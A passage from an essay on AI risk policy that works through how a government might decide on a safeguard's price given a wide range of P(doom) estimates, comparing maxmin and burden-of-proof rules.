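The safeguard from the earlier example shows when a range of probabilities is enough to settle a decision and when it isn't. The safeguard reduces the probability of a $100 trillion loss by a tenth, and the government accepts any probability of that loss from the sceptics' 0.1% to the concerned group's 25%. The table compares different prices for the safeguard.

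| Price of the safeguard | Worth buying if P is above | Advice from the range |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05% | Buy |
| $50 billion | 0.5% | None without a further rule |
| $3 trillion | 30% | Do not buy |

The government should buy the safeguard at $5 billion even if it accepts the sceptics' 0.1%, and refuse it at $3 trillion even if it accepts the concerned group's 25%, so it can settle both cases without deciding who is right. Between $10 billion and $2.5 trillion it needs another rule. Under the maxmin rule, which compares the options by their worst cases, it would use 25% and buy the safeguard at any price up to $2.5 trillion. Under a rule that required proof before spending public money, it would use 0.1% and pay at most $10 billion. Which end of the range to use therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, the question that divided Price from Narayanan and Kapoor.

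So far the example has assumed that the safeguard works. Suppose instead that it might reduce the risk by a tenth or increase it by a twentieth, for example because a restriction on careful companies lets careless ones overtake them. If P is 25%, an increase of a twentieth adds 1.25 percentage points to the risk, or $1.25 trillion to the expected loss. Although nobody's P(doom) has changed, the maxmin rule would switch from accepting the safeguard to rejecting it, even if it were free.

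Harford tells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think seriously about whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would supply it. An accurate P(doom) could be similarly unhelpful to a government, because it does not show which measures would lower the risk. Most of the surveys covered only the total risk, but the biology and Delphi studies also included estimates of how far safeguards would reduce it. Those estimates may be as unreliable as the totals, but they concern measures that a government can choose.
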